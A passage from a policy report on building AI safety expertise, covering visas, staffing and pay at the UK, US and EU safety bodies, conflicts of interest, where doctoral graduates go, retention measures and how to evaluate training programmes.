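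The chance to emigrate can also lead more people to train. When the United States expanded visas for foreign nurses around 2000, so many Filipinos enrolled in nursing courses that the Philippines gained about nine newly licensed nurses for each one who left, according to Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides. Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales found that the prospect of an H-1B visa similarly drew Indian students into computer science. This seems unlikely to work for AI safety, because few universities anywhere have staff who can supervise research on advanced models, whereas private colleges in Manila could open new nursing courses within a year or two.

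A visa is cheaper for a government than training because the applicant pays for it, but the packages that governments now offer to leading researchers are not. At £130,000 to £195,000 per student, the £54 million Global Talent Fund would pay for between 277 and 415 doctoral places, instead of 60 to 80 established researchers and their teams. Speed is a better argument for recruiting the researchers, because they can start next year, while the students would finish in 2031 at the earliest.

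Recruiting researchers from abroad can support training at home, because a shortage of supervisors limits both doctoral centres and fellowships. Five senior researchers from abroad, each supervising two doctoral students at a time, would take on two or three new students a year, or about 12 over five yearly intakes. They would also provide a quarter of the 20 supervisors that UKRI requires for a future doctoral centre in alignment. For a safety programme, a researcher's ability to teach is therefore a better reason to pay for their move than their salary or fame.

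## Hiring experts into government

A country can train or attract hundreds of AI researchers and still have nobody in government who can check a developer's safety report, because most of the researchers will work for companies or universities. If ministers want an outside researcher to test an unreleased model at short notice, the researcher will need the developer's permission, a secure place to work and perhaps a security clearance. A safety institute can arrange these in advance and keep a team together between models.

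Evaluating an AI model takes more skill than running a standard test, since a model may fail only because the testers gave it poor tools or a faulty task. IFP, a think tank in Washington, points out that testers have to try different set-ups to find out the most a model can do, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see why it succeeded or failed. An official who has never done this won't know what to ask when told that a model failed.

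### Staff and budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) employed about 250 people in August 2025, roughly 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It has since passed 100 technical staff. DSIT, then Britain's technology department, allotted it £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. The extra £120 million that HM Treasury promised in October 2026 would raise its annual budget to £100 million if ministers spread the money evenly over the last three of those years. The same package included £100 million for a national AI biosecurity laboratory, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The laboratory will probably compete with the institute for the same few specialists.

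The American equivalent is far smaller. The Trump administration renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and later to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to NIST, the federal standards agency, and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP counted about $15 million for the 2026 financial year because it included half of a two-year loan. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 of them if the centre spent nothing on computing. President Trump asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's action plan.

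The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act, so it needs lawyers and investigators as well as testers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that it has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of the safety and compliance units at 71, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that those two units needed at least 200 people.

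The EU AI Office can demand documents from a developer, order corrective action and impose fines. Britain has more people than the EU who can find a dangerous flaw, but UK AISI has none of these powers and depends on developers' cooperation. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside a public agency for information technology. It relies heavily on staff borrowed from ministries and companies, and its first director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurer Sompo Japan. In December 2025 it had about 30 staff, and ministers planned to double that number quickly and eventually reach about 200, with Britain as the model. Borrowed staff are affordable because they usually stay on their employer's pay scale, but they later return to that employer.

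| | UK AISI | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250 in August 2025 | Money for about 28 technical staff | More than 140 in 2026 |
| Budget | £60 million a year, plus a share of £120 million | $10 million a year | €46.5 million in starting funds |
| Advertised technical pay | £65,000 to £145,000 (2025) | $121,785 to $197,200 (2026) | $55,000 to $120,000 (2025), lightly taxed |
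| Nationality | Nearly any, for many technical posts | US citizens | EU citizens |

### Special pay scales and company offers

UK AISI pays its technical staff much more than ordinary civil servants. The most senior posts it advertised in 2025 paid £145,000, made up of £68,770 in normal civil service pay and a £76,230 allowance for technical talent. The allowance lets the government raise pay for a few specialists without regrading everyone else. The drawback is resentment, since a policy official of the same grade may earn less than half as much. Rigid promotion structures can also frustrate specialists, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, and extra pay doesn't fix them.

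NIST has its own pay system, but its advertised salaries do not exceed the top of the ordinary federal scale. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* offered up to $195,200 in December 2025, and its *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* offered up to $197,200 in February 2026. That is about £147,000, almost the same as the top salary in London, so pay cannot explain why the British institute is so much larger. IFP wants senior American researchers to earn more, which existing rules allow for some posts.

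The Commission's staff pay little tax, so its offers are worth more than they look. Its best-paid recruits in Brussels may take home almost as much as someone on £145,000 in London, who keeps about £89,000 ($119,000) before pension contributions.

None of the three can match the companies' pay. Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million a year, with some packages worth hundreds of millions. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. One such bonus exceeds UK AISI's basic annual budget. The maximum federal pay is around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

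A government tester on $197,200 who could earn $1 million elsewhere gives up about $800,000 a year, so another £20,000 from the Treasury would hardly change her mind. Governments have to attract her with access to unreleased models and influence over policy. UK AISI has recruited well this way, hiring Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Leung has stayed, and became vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

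Irving and other members of the Alignment Project team left in 2026 to found Resolution. Their departure may partly explain why a second round of grants became unlikely that year. Resolution is a non-profit, so a higher salary might not have kept them. An institute can limit this kind of damage by giving every large programme a deputy who could take it over.

### Slow hiring in Brussels

According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), an expert who wants to enforce the AI Act must be an EU citizen, know a second EU language well enough for the job and register in a central database. When a post falls vacant, the Commission may invite candidates who look like a good match to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. It can then offer a one-year contract and extend it to six years in total. Applications for the roughly 40 posts for 2027 closed in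 September 2026, before the EU had agreed the budget for them, so a successful applicant could wait over a year.

Hiring delays have already harmed the EU's AI Office. In autumn 2025 it still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser job had closed the previous December. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had taken effect on 2 August. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. At least two of the Office's staff moved to UK AISI that year.

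Nationality narrows the choice further. Transformer described political pressure to balance hiring among the 27 member states, although the European Commission (2026) said in a vacancy notice that it recruits on merit and reserves no posts by nationality. CAISSI hires only American citizens. An Indian researcher with a British doctorate could therefore work at UK AISI but not at either of the others. This gives Britain an advantage that costs nothing and lets it benefit from the foreign students it has helped to train.

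Security vetting can restrict the work of experts recruited from abroad. British officials normally expect about five years' residence before clearing someone for regular access to secret material. GovInsider reports that experts without a long history in the UK may be unable to share their technical knowledge in classified settings. An institute can reduce the problem by separating work that depends on secret information from work that doesn't. Research on whether models deceive their testers rarely needs such information, but testing whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon may depend on it.

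### Fellows, secondees and short contracts

Governments can also borrow experts for a year or two. In Britain, the research programme Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) has placed fellows in the technology and culture departments, the communications regulator Ofcom and a forum where digital regulators coordinate their work. The fellows study subjects such as AI regulation and safety, intellectual property and public trust in AI-generated information, according to UKRI. Such fellows can help a regulator write better rules, but testing a model's hacking ability usually requires people with different training.

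The Turing Pioneer fellowships do less for government. The UK government set aside £25.2 million for established professionals to learn about AI and apply it to a problem in their own field. In November 2026, UKRI announced 17 experts from other disciplines who appear to be the first group, which would mean about £1.5 million each. The fellows work on advancing their own subjects, so they don't help fill a shortage of testers in government.

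American universities and non-profits can lend staff to federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. CAISI also offered guest researcher arrangements, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. IFP considers staff loans a stopgap that could not sustain even a minimal version of CAISI. In December 2025 the Trump administration launched a larger scheme, the US Tech Force, to hire about 1,000 technologists for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000, with technology companies as partners.

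Experts seconded from AI companies bring the most up-to-date knowledge, but those who expect to return may hesitate to embarrass their employer. Company funding creates a milder version of this problem. In July 2025 the British government announced a fellowship, funded by $1 million from Meta, that brings engineers into government for a year to build tools with open-source AI. Meta publishes open-source models itself. The arrangement is reasonable for building a tool that summarises planning documents, but would be unwise for a team that tests Meta's models.

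### The American hiring drive of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's order of October 2023 started a drive to hire AI specialists across the federal government. A White House task force coordinated it, and the federal personnel office gave agencies direct-hire authority, which lets managers appoint qualified applicants without ranking them or giving preference to veterans. Agencies had hired more than 150 people by April 2024 and more than 250 by October, and were aiming for 500 by September 2025. These totals included jobs that support AI, such as managing data, so only some of the recruits could have tested an advanced model.

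The drive ended when Trump took office, revoked the order and froze most federal hiring. In February 2025 his administration began dismissing employees in their trial period, usually the first year or two, because they have fewer rights of appeal. Most of the AI recruits had joined within the previous year, so they were among the easiest to dismiss. Fortune (2025) cited reports that NIST might lose up to 500 of its roughly 3,400 staff. NIST ended up dismissing far fewer. The government does not seem to have published how many of the 250 AI recruits stayed.

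New recruits now face an even clearer risk of losing their jobs. Under NIST's terms for a technical post at CAISI, an appointment can begin with a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. An engineer who left a permanent job at a company could therefore be out of work because an official did not complete the certification.

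### Political change at the American centre

The centre survived the cuts of 2025, but has since lost two directors in four months. In April 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. The administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Its next choice, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July.

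Outsiders could soon see the effects. In June, Republican senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing its test results (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). By 30 September none of its six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to transfer three senior officials. In November, ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent director and was no longer publishing its research.

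Some people argue that working more closely with the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Michael Kratsios, one of the two officials the transferred staff would report to, told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). But staff who answer to the White House may find it harder to publish evidence that a favoured company's model is dangerous. The America First Policy Institute, which supports much of Trump's agenda, notes that the centre has no basis in statute. Congress could protect the centre by writing it into law, with a fixed term for the director and a duty to publish.

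### People who come from the companies they assess

Most people who understand advanced models well have worked for a company that makes them. A ban on hiring from developers would have kept Irving and Leung out of UK AISI, and Simon Möller, who came from Google, out of the EU's safety unit. Governments therefore rely mainly on disclosure and recusal. CAISI's technical staff must declare their financial interests within 30 days of starting and every year after. American law also bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their investments. The Commission also applies conflict-of-interest rules to its AI Office posts.

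Stepping aside from work on a former employer works well enough for an ordinary tester, because a former OpenAI engineer can test Google's models while colleagues test OpenAI's. It works badly if half the team came from the same company, or for a leader whose decisions affect every developer.

Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, chairs ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. He accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to remain at ARIA. In the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this a "clear conflict of interest" and asked the AI minister whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by recusal.

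Conflicts of interest are harder to police when they involve future jobs rather than past ones. A tester may soften a report because she hopes to work for the developer next year, and she has nothing to declare. Britain can make officials wait, usually for up to two years, before they take a related job, but a long unpaid wait would put off the people an institute wants to hire. The government could pay them while they wait. Paying a senior tester's salary for a year would cost £145,000, about 0.2% of UK AISI's basic annual budget, and in return she would promise not to join a developer whose models she had recently assessed.

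## Where the trained people go

Like government testers who leave for AI companies, most people with a new computing doctorate choose industry. In the United States, about 60% go straight into industry and about 3% into government. British doctoral centres publish much less about their graduates, and most have few graduates so far.

### What the British centres publish

Edinburgh's earlier centre for biomedical AI, which admitted students from 2019 to 2023, is one of the few to break down where its graduates work. As of autumn 2025, 42% were in industry, 42% in academia, 11% in research organisations and 5% in healthcare, according to AI4BI CDT's *Alumni Destinations*. The centre doesn't give the number of graduates, but the percentages fit a total of 19 (eight, eight, two and one), so one person changing jobs could move a figure by five points. Employers include AstraZeneca, the NHS and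 EPFL, a Swiss university, so at least one graduate has probably left Britain. The centre was unlikely to supply many safety researchers given its interests, which included theories of autism, the subject of one thesis listed in Biomedical AI CDT's *Alumni*.

ART-AI, the centre at Bath, has named at least 18 doctoral graduates and given the research topics of 15. Four topics are clearly about safety: recognising unfamiliar medical images, preventing delivery drones from colliding, machine learning in safety-critical engineering, and value alignment. Only the last, by Jack McKinlay, is about getting AI to act on human values. Three more are arguably about safety, including Dan Beechey's on explaining the decisions of systems that learn by trial and error. Between 27% and 47% of the 15 topics are therefore about safety. The others include prosthetic arms and facial animation.

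Thesis topics don't show where graduates went next, but the ART-AI centre has described the jobs of three of its alumni (ART-AI, 2025). Tory Frame worked on the AI Opportunities Action Plan while waiting for feedback on her thesis, and is now a senior director at the Competition and Markets Authority, where her teams monitor advanced AI. Mafalda Ribeiro builds models for biology at the company InstaDeep. Elsa Zhong returned to China as an assistant professor and led the drafting of her university's framework for governing AI. All three use their training, but none seems to be mainly a safety researcher. The centre chose which alumni to feature, so they may not be typical.

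The Safe and Trusted AI centre in London (STAI CDT) reports on its graduates individually. Its first, Patrick Henriksen, wrote a safety research thesis on verifying and repairing neural networks. Avinash Kori worked on how AI can reason about what it sees, and Mackenzie Jorgensen studied the harm AI systems do in society. Richard Willis, who has a post on a project funded by UK AISI, is still the clearest example from either centre of someone going on to safety work.

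These records will improve with time. ART-AI reports that its first students submitted their theses only in 2023–24. A first job after a doctorate is also often a temporary research post.

### From university to industry

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* has the newest large set of figures, covering university computing departments in the United States and Canada. The survey records the first jobs of 1,515 of the 2,093 people who earned American doctorates, so more than a quarter are missing. The figures cover all of computing, though AI is the most common specialty.

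Industry's share has not risen steadily during the AI boom. Among departments that reported every year, it was 60.4% in 2020, fell to 54.8% in 2024 and rose to 61.4% in 2025. *The Future of Computing Research* (2016) reported that two new PhDs went into industry for every one who entered academia, almost exactly the same ratio as in 2025.

For AI specialists, the big shift to industry came in the 2010s. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows that industry's share of new North American AI PhDs rose by about 21 percentage points between 2010 and 2019. The number entering academia stayed roughly level, and companies took most of the increase in graduates.

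| New PhDs | Year | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, North America | 2010 | 44.4% | 42.1% | Not listed |
| AI, North America | 2019 | 65.7% | 23.7% | Not listed |
| All computing, United States | 2025 | 61.7% | 32.2% | 2.9% |
| All computing, Canada | 2025 | 62.2% | 28.4% | 0% |
| Edinburgh biomedical AI | To autumn 2025 | 42% | 42% | Not listed |

Data on first jobs miss people who move later. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links published papers to American employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48% to 68% by 2019. About 2.2% of academics left for industry each year in the early 2010s, rising to 3.4% by 2021. Among academics under 40, the rate was 6.6%. If that rate held, 29% of them would leave within five years.

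The study also compared people who left academia for industry with people who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers and earning far more patents, and their pay was 63% higher than the comparison group's. The pay gap was much wider at the top. In 2021, the best-paid 1% in industry earned $1.94 million, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1% of academics, both in 2015 prices.

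These results are less useful for studying safety because the economists counted every employer outside higher education, including hospitals, as industry. A researcher who left Berkeley for a non-profit that tests models would look the same as one who left for Google. The data also end the year before ChatGPT was released.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) found in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* that having a paper accepted at a leading AI conference raised a researcher's chance of moving to a top technology company by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. They used data on 150,000 computer scientists from 2005 to 2020 and compared authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers were rejected. If all 60 students at York's safety centre had such a paper accepted, one to four more of them might leave for those companies.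 The economists estimate that such moves reduce the number of public AI papers by about 1,000 a year.

Losing a professor affects students too. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin of the University of Rochester counted 221 professors at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018. In *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), they reported that former students of the affected universities founded fewer and weaker AI start-ups after the departures, with the largest effects at the top ten universities and in deep learning. The study is old and concerns companies rather than safety, but the mechanism should apply to both, since students learn less when the expert has gone.

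*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found a net flow of researchers from academia to industry, though a noticeable number moved the other way. In the American employment data, about 70% of those who left academia were still in industry within five years, so up to 30% may have returned.

### Staying in the country

Of the 1,472 new PhDs from American universities whose location the Computing Research Association knows, 92.9% took a first job in the United States and 104 went abroad. The association doesn't give a separate rate for foreign students, who earned at least half of the computer science doctorates. If half of the group were foreign, and everyone who went abroad was among them, about 86% of the foreign graduates stayed. Departments could not locate another 621 graduates, and the true rate is probably lower because departments may lose touch more easily with people who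 leave the country.

Long-term stay rates are lower as well. Jack Corrigan, James Dunham and Remco Zwetsloot of Georgetown University found in 2022 that about 77% of the foreign students who earned American doctorates in science and technology between 2000 and 2015 were still in the country in early 2017. The figure was about 90% for Chinese graduates and about 87% for Indian graduates. These rates predate the recent changes in immigration policy.

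Canada keeps far fewer. Of the 73 graduates whose location is known, 36 stayed and 21 went to the United States. The sample is small, and the locations of another 67 graduates are unknown, but losing over a quarter of its new PhDs to one neighbour would give Canada good reason to spend money on keeping senior researchers. British centres rarely report which country their graduates go to.

More recent signs for the United States are mixed. According to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*, the data company Zeki says that the number of top AI people entering the country now only matches the number leaving. Zeki's data cover 115 countries but not China, which makes the claim hard to trust. China also depends less on experience gained abroad than it once did. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) notes that the developer DeepSeek employs only domestic researchers, many of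 whom have never studied or worked at a foreign university.

The number of people graduating with computer science doctorates may fall from about 2030, which would leave fewer to retain even if the same share stayed. New doctoral enrolments in the subject dropped 15% in 2025, although applications from abroad had risen 88% since 2022. The Computing Research Association lists visa problems among the likely causes of falling enrolments overall.

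### Whether joining a company is a loss

A student at York might finish a doctorate in AI safety, at a public cost of £130,000 or more, and then join Google DeepMind. Some people see no loss in this, arguing that safety work has to be done where the models are built. Companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A researcher inside the company can examine a model during training and have the training changed if the model deceives its testers. An academic usually sees the model only after it is finished, and can then publish a warning.

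Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) describes critics who think researchers in private laboratories raise profits without any public benefit. This goes too far for safety work, since a safer chatbot protects everyone who uses it. Their better argument is about independence. An employee who finds a serious flaw reports it to managers who want to release the model, and she may need their permission to tell anyone else. If most of the people able to recognise the flaw work for developers, ministers have to rely on what the developers tell them.

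A researcher who wrote three papers a year at a university would write about one after moving to industry. This matters for safety because a method that stays inside one company doesn't help the users of another company's models. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that industry's dominance is already affecting which safety questions researchers study.

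How much is lost when trained people join companies depends on how many stay in government and universities. If York's 60 students followed the American pattern, 37 would go to companies, 19 to academia and about two to government. The 37 might do a lot of good, but two officials could not check their work. Britain may draw more of them into government, since UK AISI is a more attractive employer than most American agencies. A government should worry less about the share who leave than about whether enough people remain to staff its testing teams and supervise the next students. Once those posts are full, another graduate in a company's safety team is probably a gain.

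The job a graduate takes also matters more than the employer. A York graduate who joins a developer's advertising team has left safety work, and so has one who becomes a lecturer and applies AI to astronomy. A table of destinations by sector would show the first as a loss to universities and the second as a success.

### Ways of keeping people

British evidence on retention is thin. *Developing AI skills in the UKRI-supported community* (Stanfield, Nelles and Vorley, 2026), published in September, drew on interviews, consultations and workshops with people whose research UKRI supports. It found that universities struggle to keep digital talent, that training is fragmented and that resources are tight. It recommends that UKRI evaluate the existing ways of retaining technical staff, which suggests that officials do not yet know which ones work.

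**Higher pay.** In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that universities should stay out of a bidding war for stars. They would raise doctoral stipends and postdoctoral pay, and limit pay growth for prominent professors. The average pay gap between industry and academia is much smaller than the gap for top researchers. According to Akcigit and colleagues, men doing AI research between 2011 and 2021 earned an average of about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women earned $113,000 and $77,000. Paying 100 postdoctoral safety researchers an extra £20,000 each would cost £2 million a year plus employer's contributions, which a funder could afford.

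None of these studies tested whether a rise of that size keeps people. A higher stipend helps students start and finish a doctorate, but it ends when they become employable elsewhere, so raising postdoctoral pay is a better way to retain them. Limiting professors' pay could backfire in AI safety, where a centre may depend on a handful of supervisors.

Universities can also offer the freedom to publish. Schneier and Sanders cite research showing that industry jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than jobs that forbid it. A researcher might therefore turn down £100,000 at a laboratory that forbids publication for £80,000 and the right to publish, but she is unlikely to turn down £500,000. Companies can also allow publication if they choose.

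An academic who works part-time for a company keeps teaching and gets access to the latest models. These arrangements are spreading. Akcigit and colleagues found that second jobs have supplied a growing share of AI academics' income since about 2017, and their records leave out most consulting. But a professor whom OpenAI pays for two days a week is not an independent judge of the company. A joint post between a university and a safety institute avoids that problem. It would give the professor access to unreleased models and the institute a steady supply of students, and I expect it would do more for independent testing than spending the same money on higher stipends.

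**Computing power.** Many academics leave because their universities lack the computing power for the research they want to do. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that public computing may matter as much as traditional research subsidies, though they did not test this. With public computing, researchers at Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre built Apertus, a public language model whose training data and development process are also public. Safety researchers can trace a fault in Apertus back to the data, which they cannot do with a commercial model. But Apertus was never meant to match the most advanced systems, so researchers who want to study those systems will not stay for it.

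A government could attach a service obligation to its training grants, requiring graduates to work in the public interest for some years or repay the money. Most of the evidence on such schemes comes from medicine. In 2009, Till Bärnighausen and David Bloom reviewed 43 studies of schemes for health workers. Participants were less likely than other workers to stay in their first post, but more likely to go on working in areas short of staff. They may have been more willing to work in those areas from the start, so the review could not show that the obligation caused them to stay there.

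An AI company could pay the £130,000 debt, which is small beside the packages that developers offer, though the government could use the money to train a replacement. The state must also have jobs to offer. CyberCorps, an American cybersecurity scholarship, becomes a loan if graduates do not find government work, and many struggled to find any after the federal hiring freeze of 2025. Obligations might also deter the applicants with the best alternatives.

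**Careers for research engineers.** Large experiments need people who can build reliable software and run tests on thousands of processors. Universities often employ these engineers on short contracts tied to one grant. They also promote people mainly for publishing papers, and an engineer may build the testing tools for ten papers without being lead author of any. EPSRC has funded fellowships for research software engineers since 2016, but when a fellowship ends, the engineer needs a permanent post with a senior grade to move up to. A university could create one by sharing the engineer's salary among several grants. Few good studies examine whether such posts keep people, so UKRI could sensibly start there when it begins the evaluation that Stanfield and colleagues recommend.

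## Judging whether a programme worked

An evaluator needs to know where graduates went to work, and also has to estimate where they would have gone without the programme. Officials need to prepare for this before the first student arrives. They decide what the programme is for, choose results that match that purpose, collect data on participants from the first day, find similar people who did not take part, and follow both groups for years. If nobody keeps a list of unsuccessful applicants in the first year, an evaluator in the fifth year will struggle to find a comparison group.

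### Choosing results that match the purpose

The British government's industrial master's programme in AI began in 2019. Companies paid for students' courses or gave them work placements, and the Institute of Coding, a university-based organisation, matched companies with universities. Officials aimed in the business case for 200 places in the first year and expected about £5 million from companies. Campbell-Jack, Lillis and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Industrial Masters in AI (IMAI) programme*, counted 125 places and about £1.3 million by the third year. Officials had left both of the business case's figures out of the institute's grant agreement, so its staff could fairly say that they had met the targets they had agreed to.

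The evaluation includes a "Benefit Cost Ratio" of 3.3, which is the £1.3 million from companies divided by £394,000 of public money. This ratio measures leverage rather than benefit, because the companies' money is part of the cost of training the students. The benefit is whatever the graduates can do that they could not have done otherwise.

Queen's University Belfast made a different mistake with the Cyber-AI Hub, a programme to give Northern Ireland more people who can apply AI to cyber security. The hub runs from 2023 to 2027 with £10.4 million of public money and £4.5 million from the university and companies. According to Steer Economic Development's *Evaluation of the Cyber AI Hub* (2025), an interim study, the target was 15 doctoral graduates and the university recruited exactly 15 students. Two have left, so the hub will miss its target even if everyone else finishes. The original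 business case had planned for 18 students and assumed that 10% to 40% would drop out.

One of the two left for a job in the local cyber security industry. That is a failure if officials count completed doctorates, but arguably a success if they count skilled people working in Northern Ireland.

A target can also be too easy. Canada's AI chairs supervised 254 graduates in 2022–23 and 310 in 2023–24, almost double the target of 160 set for March 2026. These figures come from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), which also reports that Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022. The share might have fallen further without the chairs, but officials who looked only at the number of supervised graduates would not have noticed the fall.

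The Canadian department judged the strategy by its effects on business, research, skilled staff and the country's international standing. Safety expertise was not among the intended outcomes. Interviewees said the chairs' flexible five-year funding let researchers move quickly into new subjects such as AI safety, but the department did not count how many had.

### Collecting data from the first day

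Campbell-Jack and colleagues interviewed 23 people about the industrial master's, none of them students, and received 12 replies to a survey of 442 companies. They could not say who the students were, whether they had passed or whether they had found jobs in AI. Student outcomes were outside the evaluators' remit, partly because the Institute of Coding did not have to collect data on individual students. Even its list of universities was unreliable, since one university listed as a past participant said it had never received a student through the programme.

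A basic record of 125 students would have cost very little. For each student, a university could note the course, the sponsor, an email address that will still work after graduation, and permission to link the record to other data. It should also ask on the first day what the student would have done without the place, because the answer will be less reliable three years later, when the student knows how things turned out.

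The government hired Steer in the Cyber-AI Hub's first year, early enough to plan what data to collect. Even so, Steer had to search LinkedIn to find out what the first 12 people to complete the hub's master's strand were doing. It found profiles for nine. Two had new employers, two seemed to be with their old ones, three were studying and two listed no employer. Steer warned that profiles can be out of date. In its conclusions, it gave a different breakdown that covers 12 people, but did not explain the change.

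American officials have also used online sources. The research organisation NORC describes in *Graduate Research Fellowship Program Pilot Project* how it built software to collect the career histories of people with fellowships from NSF, the American research funder. This method is cheaper than a survey and does not depend on replies, but it may work badly for safety staff in government, who often cannot describe their work in public.

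Some funders mainly collect examples of success. In its *Annual Monitoring Survey for ICASE 2024/25*, which covers doctorates run with industry, the research council EPSRC asked universities for "success stories" and up to two of their "best case studies". It collects student outcomes separately, through an online reporting system. The best cases can show what is possible, but a funder that wants to know what is typical should choose students at random and describe what happened to them.

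### How many safety researchers a grant adds

A hypothetical example shows how to estimate additionality, or what a grant achieved that would not have happened anyway. The only real figures in it are the £117 million for the 12 British doctoral centres and the expected minimum of 600 students.

Suppose 40% of the students, or 240 people, would have done a similar doctorate anyway, with money from a university, a company or another grant. The other 360 would not have done one without the programme. If a quarter of those 360 go on to work in AI safety, the programme has added 90 safety researchers, at a cost of £1.3 million of public money each. Both percentages are guesses, and changing them changes the result a great deal.

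| Would have done a similar doctorate anyway | 10% of the rest go into safety | 25% of the rest | 50% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 people, £2.4 million each | 120 people, £975,000 each | 240 people, £488,000 each |
| 40% | 36 people, £3.3 million each | 90 people, £1.3 million each | 180 people, £650,000 each |
| 70% | 18 people, £6.5 million each | 45 people, £2.6 million each | 90 people, £1.3 million each |

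The highest cost estimate is 13 times the lowest, and nobody has published the data that would show which estimate is most accurate. Even the lowest is well above the £130,000 to £195,000 cost of training a student.

The example counts the whole £117 million as spending on safety, which is unfair to the centres because most were set up for other purposes. It also assumes that a centre has no effect on students who would have done a doctorate anyway. If 24 of those 240 moved into safety because of what they learned at the centre, the total would rise to 114 and the cost would fall to about £1 million each. But some of the 90 might have entered safety without a doctorate, perhaps through a short fellowship. If a third would have done so, only 60 are additional and the cost is nearly £2 million each.

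### Finding people to compare with

Evaluators often estimate a programme's effect by asking participants what would have happened without it, but participants have reasons to overstate the effect. In the Canadian survey, officials asked 120 AI chairs and 72 replied. Of those, 42%, or about 30, said their research would not have happened without the money. The department also interviewed 38 people, all of whom ran the strategy, advised on it or received money from it. It acknowledged that it was hard to separate the strategy's effects from those of other federal AI programmes, but it did not use a comparison group.

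Evaluators can sometimes learn from records what participants leave out. One company provided 20 of the 55 places in the first year of Britain's industrial master's. It told the evaluators that it had continued an existing arrangement with a university, and the places were open only to its own employees. Without those 20, the three-year total falls from 125 to 105. Another company's 13 scholarships may also have gone ahead without the programme, which would leave 92.

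Comparing results before and after a programme is little better, because other things change too. People told Steer that generative AI had reduced demand for entry-level staff in cyber security. The hub's master's graduates may therefore have more trouble finding work than earlier graduates did, even if their course is better.

A stronger method is to compare people who won funding with people who narrowly missed it. Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021) did this for NSF's graduate fellowships in *Training across the academy*. NSF gives honourable mentions to strong applicants who do not receive money, and most of them pay for their doctorates by working as research or teaching assistants. The researchers followed 3,678 winners and honourable mentions from 1995 to 2005 over 16 years. They matched the two groups on pre-award characteristics to avoid mistaking differences in ability for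 effects of the money.

Winning a fellowship raised the chance of completing a doctorate by 2.5 percentage points and the chance of taking an academic research job by 4.3 points. It had no statistically significant effect on getting a tenure-track post, the usual route to a permanent professorship. Winners also published more and were more likely to write papers with their supervisors.

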